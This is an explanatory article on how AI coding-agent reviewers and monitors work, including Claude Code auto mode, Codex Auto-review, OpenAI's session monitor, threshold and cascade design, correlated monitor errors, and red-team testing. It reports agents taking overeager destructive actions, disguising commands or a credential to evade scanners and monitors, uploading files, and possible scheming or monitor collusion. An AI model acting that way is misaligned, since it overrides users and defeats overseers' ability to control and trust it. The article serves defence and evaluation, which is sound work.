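Because of this order, a developer's personal exception overrides a company's soft denial against changing a shared database. The company needs a hard denial or an ordinary deny rule to prevent that. An administrator can also remove dozens of restrictions by accident when trying to add one, because a new list of soft denials replaces every built-in soft denial unless it includes the keyword that keeps the defaults.

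Auto mode ignores reviewer policies stored inside the project, because otherwise a repository downloaded from a stranger could include its own exceptions. But the reviewer does read CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions to the agent that projects often include. This lets a team write "never force push" once for both the agent and the reviewer, but it also means a user should read that file before running auto mode on an unfamiliar project.

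### Work passed between agents

An agent can hand part of its task to another agent, called a subagent, and this can make an unauthorised action look authorised. Suppose the user asks for a report on old files and the main agent tells a subagent to delete them. The subagent receives the main agent's instruction in place of the user's message, so a reviewer that checked only the subagent's actions would find a clear request to delete the files.

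Auto mode therefore checks the instruction before the subagent starts, when the reviewer can still compare it with what the user said. It then reviews the subagent's actions under the same rules as the main agent's. When the subagent finishes, the reviewer examines its whole history, because something the subagent read may have hijacked it. If the reviewer finds a problem, auto mode still delivers the subagent's report to the main agent, but adds a warning. This preserves useful work, but it relies on the main agent to heed the warning, and agents in other tests often made poor use of advice. The main agent's further actions still go through the usual checks.

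### What follows a denial

After a denial, the agent gets a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. A false alarm then usually leads to only one retry. If denials ended the session, even a 0.4% false positive rate would be a serious nuisance, because an agent would face an average of one false alarm per 250 harmless actions.

Letting the agent continue also gives it more chances to get a harmful action approved. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 43% of the time in three attempts and 98% of the time in twenty. Real attempts are not independent, because the reviewer will often reject similar commands for the same reason. The risk still grows with the number of attempts, and auto mode limits this risk by stopping after three denials in a row or 20 in a session and asking the user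 what to do.

When an agent runs unattended, nobody is there to ask, so in March auto mode ended such runs at the limit. By November, it still blocked the action but let the agent keep working. This avoids losing hours of work to a few false alarms, but it also removes the limit on attempts when nobody is watching. A team that leaves agents running overnight should consider adding its own limit.

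If the reviewer returns no verdict on an action, for instance because its answer is unreadable, auto mode denies the action. But if the reviewer is unavailable for the final check on a subagent, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a note to verify the work.

Administrators can also use denials to find mistakes in the policy. Repeated blocks on the same internal website probably mean it belongs inside the trust boundary, while repeated blocks on a routine command may justify an allow rule. If the user wanted a one-off action, the simplest remedy is to ask for it explicitly and let the agent try again, because widening the policy for a single case would leave a permanent gap.

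### What auto mode's two stages miss

The reviewer's quick first stage outputs only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage gets nearly the same input but reasons before deciding. This overlap in input lets the system reuse most of the first stage's computation.

Adding the second stage cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the miss rate on the 52 real overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. The second stage therefore removed about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also let through about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. This tradeoff is good when a false alarm interrupts someone every few minutes and most damage is reversible. If one deletion could be disastrous, it might be better to follow the first stage's verdict.

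In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misread the user's consent. One user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the reviewer accepted this as permission for a force-push. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier. The reviewer found words that resembled approval and didn't check whether they covered the damage the action could do. This may be why the stage that reasons misses more than the stage that doesn't, since reasoning gives it a chance to rationalise approving the action.

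Anthropic tried rewording the instructions and found no fix that did more good than harm. A better detector of dangerous commands wouldn't help much either, because the reviewer had usually detected them already. Hard denials address the problem because apparent consent can't override them, but they suit only actions that users rarely want. For other actions, a user can reduce the risk by saying exactly what the agent may change.

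### Codex Auto-review

By default, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox that limits file changes to chosen directories and blocks network access. Its reviewer, Auto-review, considers only requests to cross those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them, and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer way four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Before Auto-review, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

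The two products compare as follows:

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most shell commands and anything else outside the first two tiers | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or its policy |
| Agent's visible prose | Removed | Included |
| Tool results | Removed, apart from selected facts | Included where relevant |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | Removed | Removed |
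| Limit on denials | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |

The sandbox makes Codex easier to supervise and sets firm limits that don't depend on a model's judgment. Willison wants this kind of protection by default and is unconvinced by AI-based defences against prompt injection because their verdicts can vary from one run to the next. But a reviewer that can approve exceptions to the sandbox's limits reintroduces that uncertainty. The sandbox also doesn't prevent damage inside it. An agent that deletes the project's own source code may never trigger a review, and Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harms in their tests would not have reached its reviewer.

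The Codex reviewer receives tool results and can run its own read-only checks, so it can find out where job "abc123" came from. It is also exposed to hostile text and to the agent's account of itself, both of which Anthropic chose to exclude. Anthropic's test favoured excluding them, but it used Anthropic's models and instructions, so the result may not carry over to Codex.

Auto mode and Codex also limit denials differently. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent in auto mode would reach 20 denials after about 5,000 harmless actions. Codex counts only recent reviews, so occasional false alarms don't add up over a long run. OpenAI also lets the user approve one denied action for a single retry. The retry still goes to the reviewer, which can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

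Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer, a GPT-5.4 model with little reasoning, denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It also denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run hostile code, reveal secrets or upload data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowers that second figure to 90.2%. They say the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and that the researchers often agreed. Even so, the 90.2% figure is more relevant to someone whose main worry is deleted data.

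The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% is only a rough false positive rate, because people who approve requests out of habit will have let some bad ones through. Codex's 9.7% miss rate on overeager actions doesn't show that it is better than Anthropic's auto mode, which missed 17%, because OpenAI used invented cases and Anthropic used real ones.

OpenAI advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox, for example by adding one specific directory where the agent may write, before making the reviewer more permissive. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against a scheming model, meaning one that strategically hides its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary, or do its damage inside the sandbox without making a request.

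### Monitoring after the action

OpenAI uses a different check to look for hidden aims in the coding agents that its own staff use. The monitor, which OpenAI described in March 2026, reads everything the agent read, did and wrote, including its chain of thought. Because it doesn't have to decide before each action, it can use OpenAI's most powerful model, which was then GPT-5.4 Thinking, to examine a whole session. It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the remainder came from unusual or local setups. The more serious cases go to a person within 30 minutes, which may be soon enough to investigate a model that is working against its users but is too late to stop an agent from deleting a database.

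SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reports that the monitor examined tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. No real session triggered a highest-severity alert, the level for rare and serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate alerts, at most about one in 10,000, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system. Some agents in the flagged sessions disguised commands to avoid monitoring or tried to upload files to the public internet, usually to complete the task.

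These counts don't include what the monitor missed. It flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but employees report only what they notice, and they too would miss a model that hides its aims well. In October 2026 METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found new vulnerabilities in three weeks.

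Readers also objected that OpenAI was using a model to watch itself, and that a model that was scheming might not report it. A researcher who works on the monitor agreed that OpenAI needed to measure the risk of collusion. In defence of using the strongest model, the researcher said that most of the misbehaviour seen so far came from an obsession with completing the task, or appearing to complete it, and that a capable monitor has no obvious reason to hide that. OpenAI also runs several monitors, including older models, on every session.

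With several monitors, a problem is more likely to be reported even if one model fails to flag it. This would help less if similar training had given the models the same hidden aim, and older models may be too weak to notice what a newer one is doing. The earlier finding that models judge their own actions leniently only partly applies here, because those models rated an action they had just taken in the same conversation, whereas the monitor reads the session from outside.

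Reading a whole session can also reveal harm that no single action shows. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods and kept trying when a restriction stopped it. In one case, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential, so the model disguised the credential and openly stated in its reasoning that it did this to avoid the scanner. Each step could look acceptable to a reviewer that saw only that step.

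OpenAI suspended internal access to the model and added a monitor that follows the session as it develops. If the monitor detects signs that the agent is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One missed command would have stopped every process the agent had permission to stop, but it timed out. A monitor of this kind can interrupt a harmful plan partway through, but a developer still needs a reviewer to check any single command that could do serious damage by itself before it runs.

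## Setting thresholds and combining several checks

Auto mode's quick first stage catches more overeager actions than the two stages together, but it also flags far more harmless ones. A developer choosing between settings like these needs to know how common dangerous actions are, because that determines how many of the alarms will be false.

### When harm is rare

Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 actions reaching a check are dangerous. This base rate is an assumption. With the error rates that Anthropic measured for auto mode's reviewer, the results would be:

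| | Both stages | First stage alone |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 83% | 93.4% |
| False positive rate | 0.4% | 8.5% |
| Dangerous actions caught | 83 | 93 |
| False alarms | about 400 | about 8,500 |
| Precision | about 17% | about 1% |

At two minutes per alarm, a person would need 16 hours to read the alarms from the two stages combined and 286 hours to read those from the first stage alone. In auto mode, a false alarm usually leads only to a retry, so a precision of 17% is tolerable. It would be much harder to accept if every alarm went to a person.

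Perfect recall, with the two stages catching all 100 dangerous actions, would raise precision only from 17% to 20%, whereas halving the false positive rate would raise it to 29%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08%, a fifth of its present level.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that looks for computer break-ins. The fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the harm is. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of them produced by two intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. With 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, precision would be about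 2%, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to stop paying attention.

An experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026 fits that prediction. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but that would not explain why the rate fell during the session.

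### Choosing a threshold from the costs of errors

A developer can choose between thresholds by putting a cost on each kind of error. If b is the base rate, the average cost per action is

b × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − b) × false positive rate × cost of a false alarm

In the example above, using the first stage alone would catch about ten more dangerous actions and raise about 8,100 more false alarms, or roughly 780 for each extra catch. If a false alarm takes 30 seconds to handle, the stricter setting is worthwhile only when the average missed action would do more than six and a half hours' worth of damage. Deleting a customer database would do far more damage than that and deleting a scratch file far less, so one threshold is unlikely to suit both.

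Kramár and colleagues used a similar calculation for their Gemini probes. They gave a weight of 50 to flagging ordinary traffic, 5 to missing an attack and 2 to flagging a harmless security question, then chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on validation data. They gave security questions a low weight because they consider an occasional false alarm there acceptable, whereas they think ordinary users should almost never trigger one.

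Suppose a probe has these error rates at three thresholds (the numbers are invented):

| Threshold | Ordinary prompts flagged | Attacks missed | Security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.0% | 5% | 20% |
| Middle | 0.4% | 10% | 10% |
| High | 0.1% | 20% | 4% |

With the Gemini weights, the middle threshold scores 50 × 0.4 + 5 × 10 + 2 × 10 = 90. The best threshold changes with the weight on missed attacks:

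| Threshold | Missed attack weighted 1 | Missed attack weighted 5 | Missed attack weighted 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 115 | **190** |
| Middle | 50 | **90** | 240 |
| High | **33** | 113 | 413 |

The weights of 50 and 5 apply to error rates rather than numbers of errors, so they do not make one false alarm ten times as bad as one missed attack. Among 100,000 prompts with 100 attacks, one percentage point of false positives is 999 harmless prompts, while one percentage point of misses is a single attack. At that base rate, a missed attack counts as much as about 100 false alarms. If only one prompt in 100,000 were an attack, it would count as much as about 10,000. A developer who copies the weights without considering the base rate may therefore set a very different policy.

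Kramár and colleagues originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the miss rates were extremely high. With their selected probe design, the change reduced the share of short attacks missed from 16.71% to 8.58% and increased the share of ordinary short prompts flagged from 0.21% to 0.7%.

The change also reversed the ranking of two detectors. The probe had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash under the original weights (0.88% against 1.32%), but a higher one under the new weights (2.64% against 2.04%). Flash's verdicts were the same in both comparisons. Anyone comparing detectors should settle the weights before seeing the results, since it is easy to find weights that favour a particular product.

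### Cascades

Many cases are easy enough for a probe, which takes little compute, to classify alone. In a cascade with two thresholds, the probe allows anything that scores at or below the lower threshold and blocks anything that scores at or above the upper one. Cases in between go to a language model, whose verdict is final.

To find good thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a system that sends every prompt to the language model. They sort the prompts by probe score and gradually let the probe classify more of them instead, working inward from the highest and lowest scores. At each step, they choose the end that adds the least error per language model call avoided. Sometimes the error falls, because the probe correctly classifies a prompt that the language model gets wrong.

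A probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower test error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. The evidence is much stronger for the saving than for the gain in accuracy, because the error bars are wide and most overlap. The error was lowest when the probe passed only a small share of prompts to Flash (the paper gives both 3% and 8%), and passing on more increased it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every level of spending, even though the estimate left out the cost of Pro's thinking.

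A developer with a fixed budget can instead set the share of cases to send to the language model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tested several ways of selecting those cases, including taking the ones with scores closest to the median, where the probe's classification should be least certain. This method makes sense on a test set with many harmful examples. In traffic where one case in 1,000 is harmful, the median case is plainly harmless, so it would be better to send the cases with the highest scores.

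Anthropic's auto mode uses a different kind of cascade, in which the second stage checks only actions that the first has flagged. The second stage can remove a flag but can't add one, so false positives and recall both fall.

An invented example shows the difference between the two designs. A probe scores 100 harmful actions and 10,000 harmless ones. Of the harmful actions, 60 score high, 30 medium and 10 low. Of the harmless actions, 50 score high, 500 medium and the rest low. The language model catches 90% of the harmful actions it checks and flags 2% of the harmless ones, whatever the probe's score.

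| Arrangement | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Language model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe blocks high scores only | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| Probe blocks high and middling scores | 90 | 550 | 0 |
| Probe blocks high scores, model decides middling ones | 87 | 60 | 530 |
| Model decides both high and middling scores | 81 | 11 | 640 |
| Model decides everything | 90 | 200 | 10,100 |

Letting the language model cancel high-scoring alarms removes 49 false alarms but lets through six harmful actions. In both cascades, the ten harmful actions with low scores get through without the language model checking them. The lower threshold therefore has to be set cautiously, as in auto mode's first stage.

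### Any alarm, or all in agreement

When two checks examine every action, the developer can block an action if either check raises an alarm (the "any alarm" rule) or only if both do (the "all must agree" rule). The "any alarm" rule catches more harm but flags more harmless actions, and the "all must agree" rule does the opposite. A cascade in which later checks can only cancel earlier alarms follows the "all must agree" rule. Requiring every check to approve an action before it runs is an "any alarm" rule, because a single objection blocks the action.

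Suppose each check misses 10% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, both checks miss the same harmful action 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. But if the second check also misses half of what the first one misses, the joint miss rate is 10% × 50% = 5%. The table assumes that the checks share false alarms to the same extent:

| Rule | Missed, independent errors | Missed, half shared | Flagged, independent errors | Flagged, half shared |
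|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 1% | 5% | 1.99% | 1.5% |
| All must agree | 19% | 15% | 0.01% | 0.5% |

Shared errors reduce the benefit of a second check under either rule. Compared with independent checks, the "any alarm" rule lets through five harmful actions in 100 instead of one, and the "all must agree" rule produces 50 times as many false alarms.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the checks' miss rates are m₁ and m₂ and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

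joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂))

If two checks each miss 10% of the cases they should catch, both miss 1% + 9% × ρ of those cases, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.25 gives a joint miss rate of 3.25%, and if half of each check's misses are shared, the correlation is about 0.44. The joint rate cannot exceed the lower of the two miss rates. For checks that miss 10% and 5%, it is 0.5% if their errors are independent and could be as high as 5%.

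A developer therefore can't use the two checks' separate error rates to predict how well they will work together. The developer has to run both on the same harmful cases and count how many get past both. With 50 such cases, a joint miss rate of 1% would produce an average of 0.5 misses and a rate of 5% would produce 2.5, a difference too small to rely on. With 500 cases, the averages would be 5 and 25.

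Anthropic's experiment with the paid testers provides such a count, because auto mode's reviewer judged the same 1,053 commands. The reviewer blocked 937 and the testers blocked 143, including only six that the reviewer allowed, so 110 commands (10.4%) got past both. Independent errors would have given about 9.5%, so the two kinds of check failed almost independently. But a second check also needs to be good at the task, and the testers caught so little that adding them reduced the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

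### How often models make the same mistakes

Two language models usually share more errors than auto mode and the testers did. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true. The correlation between two models' errors averaged about 0.25 for their answers and 0.28 for one type of probe that read their activations. Using probes instead of answers reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. The probes' errors overlapped at least as much as the answers' did, so the reduction came only from the probes being more accurate.

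Choosing models from different families reduced shared errors only slightly. For the same type of probe, the error correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both checks accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so testing the particular pair is much more informative than checking whether the models come from different companies.

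Gorbett and colleagues measure part of this overlap without knowing the right answers. They give both models two opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and its reverse. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one, the test misses the shared error, so it gives only a minimum estimate of the overlap.

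*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that shared errors were common across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when those came from different companies and had different designs. Replacing two weak checks with two strong ones should therefore reduce the number of misses, but both checks may share a larger proportion of the misses that remain.

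Adding more models has a limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. For n judges with an average error correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. If every new judge were equally correlated with the others, adding more judges could never raise this above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. A majority vote scored 72.0%, and the best single judge scored 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel.

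These questions are harder to settle than whether a command deletes a database, and people often disagree about the answers. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the shared "errors" may reflect an interpretation the models share. The number of effective votes was also about two when models chose the better of two responses, a task closer to a critic's work.

Correlations between pairs of checks can also understate the risk that every check fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, reports that on open-ended maths, coding and science questions, all the models were wrong together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as expected from the pairwise correlations. Some problems are too hard for every model. A developer who combines three or more checks should count the cases that get past all of them, not just those that get past each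 pair.

The closest evidence to a working safety check comes from *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026), in which 24 open-weight models looked for backdoors planted in code. Good monitors tended to agree because they found the same backdoors, while weak monitors disagreed largely because each made its own mistakes. Choosing monitors for their disagreement can therefore produce a panel of bad monitors. A partner from a different model family was no better than an equally skilled one from the same family. A panel's advantage over its best member shrank as the members improved, and no way of selecting for low correlation beat the single best monitor.

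A panel can still be a better use of money than a stronger model at the same price. Jha cites earlier work by Koran and colleagues, in which 94.6% of varied panels of five cheap monitors beat a single call to a stronger model at roughly equal cost. All of those monitors used the same underlying model with different instructions or training. Jha also warns that such findings depend on which monitors are tested. One difference between model families was statistically significant with 22 monitors but disappeared when two more were added.

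### Giving each check different evidence

Two checks can also fail together because they read the same misleading document. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested this with simulated supplier payments. Four small models each checked every payment against three sources: the invoice email, the company's record of the supplier and the supplier's website. Each monitor was one model reading one source, which gave 12 monitors. Some attacks were designed to get a fraudulent payment approved, and others to get a correct one blocked.

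Every attack that reliably got fraud approved worked through one of the sources and fooled only the monitors that read it. Whether two monitors failed together depended much more on a shared source than on a shared model family. Zanolini therefore compared ordinary vote counting with a rule that approves a payment when the monitors in favour have together read at least two different sources. This rule and the best voting rule both approved about 0.1% of frauds, but the source rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the voting rule blocked 7.4%. A simple majority vote blocked 57% of correct payments, because messages addressed to the monitors persuaded many of them to reject such payments.

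Counting sources does better than a two-out-of-three vote only when such messages can persuade the monitors. With Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which ignored the messages, the vote did as well as counting sources. Requiring all three monitors to approve still blocked 31% of correct payments, because falsifying any one source was enough to make the monitor reading it object.

The source rule also had a weak point. One attack caused ten of the 12 small monitors to reject correct payments, and the two that still approved them both read the invoice. A forged invoice could have produced the same two approvals for a fraud, so no rule based on those 12 verdicts could have distinguished the correct payments from the fraud. Adding a simple program that compared the payment with the supplier record solved this for the attacks in the study, because text can't make such a program ignore a matching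 account number.

The company with the file-sending agent could apply the same idea by having one check read the attachment and another look up the file's label in the document system. If someone had marked the salary list as public, the second check would approve the email, but the first could still recognise the salaries. That protection would disappear if the first check also received the label and trusted it.

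## Testing the checks against an adversary

The company's two checks on outgoing email might catch every honest mistake with the salary list and still fail against someone who studies them and tries again after each refusal. To find out, the company has to attack its own checks or pay someone else to do it. The test has six steps:

1. State what the check must prevent, what the attacker knows and what the attacker can change.
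2. Build harmful cases, along with harmless cases that closely resemble them.
3. Fix the threshold on separate data.
4. Attack the check, using several methods and increasing effort.
5. Repair the weaknesses, then rerun the cases that the check used to get right.
6. Retest on attacks that the people making the repairs have never seen.

### What the attacker knows and can change

"The agent must not leak data" is too vague to test. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to turn such rules into requirements for the safeguards, and to name the people the safeguards must stop and any assumptions. The company might require its checks to stop an outsider from obtaining a confidential file by sending the agent emails or documents. Passing that test would show little about an employee or the agent itself, because they can change different things:

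| Attacker | Can change | Cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Text in the emails and documents that the agent reads | The user's request and the files' labels |
| Employee | The request, and the labels on the employee's own files | The checks' instructions |
| The agent | Its commands, their order and its explanations | The user's messages and the checks' instructions |

The company also has to decide how much the attacker knows. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol in which the attacker knows the policy that the check enforces. This is a sensible assumption for a commercial product, since anyone with Claude Code, for example, can print auto mode's default rules with a single command. The number of attempts the attacker gets also matters, especially if the attacker can see each verdict and adjust.

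### Harmful cases and harmless near misses

A check could stop every harmful case by blocking everything, so the test also needs harmless cases that are easy to confuse with the harmful ones. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 scenarios in which the operation stays the same and only the evidence of permission changes. Each scenario has two versions where the permission is valid and two where it isn't, for instance because someone has revoked it. A reviewer that always approves, or always blocks, gets half the versions wrong. For the file-sending agent, one version could include the finance director's current approval to send the salary list to the auditors, and another could include an approval that the director later withdrew.

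Near misses also show when a check is blocking actions for the wrong reason. In one run, a small Qwen model had to give its verdict in a structured format. None of the 80 forbidden operations got through, but 58 of them were stopped only because the program couldn't read the model's answer, and just ten of the 80 permitted operations went ahead. When the researchers forced the answers into a readable format, still no forbidden operations got through, and 71 permitted ones went ahead.

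In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code's reviewer a stronger model. It missed one of the 24 actions it should have blocked, down from ten, but only because the new model refused to answer whenever the second stage consulted it, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

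Their main test used the deliberately vague infrastructure requests that Ji and colleagues had written, and compared the reviewers in three products:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions blocked | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11 of 24 (46%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 6 of 84 (7%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 7 of 35 (20%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the reviewers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. Each judged its own agent's actions, so the table can't be used to rank the products.

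Much of this result is due to requests that didn't state the permitted scope. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope cases, the action broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, the benchmark might allow the agent to delete only the user's own files, though the user had never said so. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the permitted scope to each request and resubmitted the same actions, miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false blocks fell as well. A developer should therefore test with requests as people actually write them, to measure the risk in use, and again with the limits stated, to measure how well the reviewer applies a rule it has.

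Small changes in wording can also change the agent's behaviour. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) found in *Overeager Coding Agents* that Claude Code took no overeager actions when the prompt stated what the user had authorised. When they removed that statement from the same scenarios, the rate of overeager actions was 17.1%.

Even the placement of an instruction can decide a test's result. *Ajar* (2026) instructed Claude Code to propose particular calls and recorded auto mode's verdicts on them. When the instruction was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call, probably because the reviewer treats a specific request from the user as permission. *Ajar* had to move the instruction to the system prompt, which holds standing instructions to the model, to get verdicts that reflected the calls themselves.

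### How hard to attack

The developer should fix the threshold before the attacks begin, using data excluded from the final score. Otherwise the developer can easily pick a threshold that happens to suit the test cases but would do worse on new ones.

Many developers test a defence by running a published collection of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises this practice because those attacks worked on earlier models and nobody has adapted them to the defence under test. The paper argues that a convincing test needs strong adaptive attacks and should include human attackers, because people regularly find methods that automated searches miss.

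The method used to generate attacks can greatly change the measured miss rate. Google DeepMind's selected probe missed 8.58% of plainly worded short attacks but 42.46% of those that automated red-teaming had rewritten. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports a similar effect for a monitor that OpenAI once used in production. The monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on the method.

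The accompanying paper, Davies (2026), *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, breaks this range down. When the testers trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, the miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 20.8% depending on how far they had optimised it. Even with each method at its best level of optimisation, the monitor missed 6.4% of attacks made by optimised prompting and 23.0% of those made by editing the agent's transcript. The testers developed every attack against substitute monitors before trying it on the real one, so keeping the real monitor away from attackers would not have prevented these misses.

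Test attacks can also be unrealistically easy to catch. If the agent's reasoning mentions a side task that doesn't appear in the instructions the monitor sees, the monitor may flag that mismatch instead of the harm. An agent playing the attacker may also behave differently because it suspects a test. Davies therefore says testers need a separate argument for why their attacks are informative about real use, and considers making that argument convincingly an open problem.

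### Repairing and retesting: the Apollo trial

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, put Claude Code's auto mode through attack, repair and retesting in a two-week pilot. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) reports that its testers inserted failures of varying severity into records of real coding sessions. They also used existing test collections and ran live tests in which the harmful actions did not come from the agent's ordinary behaviour. Anthropic, which published the results in August, describes three sets of inserted attacks, covering broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats.

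Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, along with recommendations. Anthropic repaired the reviewer mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tested the repaired version on a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to.

The held-out set matters because a developer can fix a known attack without fixing the weakness behind it. For example, if one of the shared attacks uploads source code to a particular website, adding that site to a list of forbidden destinations would stop the attack and pass a retest on the shared set, but the same upload to any other site would still work. The developer can't tailor a fix to the held-out attacks because they have never seen them.

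On the held-out set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and held-out sets together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the held-out set also started at 12%, the result for 1,000 held-out attacks would be:

| | Caught after repair | Missed after repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught before repair | 862 | 18 | 880 |
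| Missed before repair | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Total | 922 | 78 | 1,000 |

So for every ten attacks the check newly caught after the repairs, it missed about three that it had caught before. Whether such repairs help overall depends on how good the check was to begin with. At the same rates of gain and loss, a check that initially missed fewer than about 4% of attacks would have become worse.

The total alone doesn't show the 18 new misses, which is why step 5 includes rerunning old cases. Jing and colleagues found the same problem with permitted requests. In five of six runs, after the review format changed, the reviewer allowed some that it had previously blocked but blocked others that it had previously allowed. In a separate test, adding a second reviewer removed one wrong approval and blocked 171 legitimate requests. Anthropic doesn't report how its repairs affected false alarms in the Apollo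 trial, so the burden on users is unclear.

The held-out result is good evidence that the repairs worked on more than the attacks Anthropic had seen. But the same team made both sets in the same short project, so another team's attacks might differ more. Apollo also compared the old and new versions on the same attacks, so the comparison doesn't show how the new version would perform against someone who studied it and adapted their attacks.

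Apollo chose attacks to find the reviewer's weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower than the 7% in this test. Anthropic describes the attacks as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. A miss rate also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a check misses 5% of attempts to steal data and 25% of overeager deletions. It misses 7% overall if 90% of the cases are thefts (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25%), but 23% if 90% are deletions. In March, auto mode missed 17% of real overeager actions, which had no malicious intent behind them.

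### Comparing the check with people

In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic compared auto mode with the people it replaces. A research vendor planted one dangerous command in each session. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of them.

With so many sessions, the sampling error is small. If the commands are independent, the 95% intervals are about 12% to 16% for the testers and 87% to 91% for auto mode. That assumption matters more for auto mode, because Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands there were. If Anthropic reused a small set, auto mode's score depends on how it handled those few.

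The human testers were probably less careful in the test environment because none of their own code was at stake. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers refused, so we can't tell from the study how well they distinguished dangerous commands from ordinary ones.

Planting only one command per session kept the testers from learning to look for more, but it also meant that each tester provided only one answer. The catch rate of 13.6% could therefore mean that about one tester in seven reads everything carefully, or that every tester notices about one dangerous command in seven. In the first case, a company could use the careful testers as reviewers, but the second would suggest that nobody is reliable.

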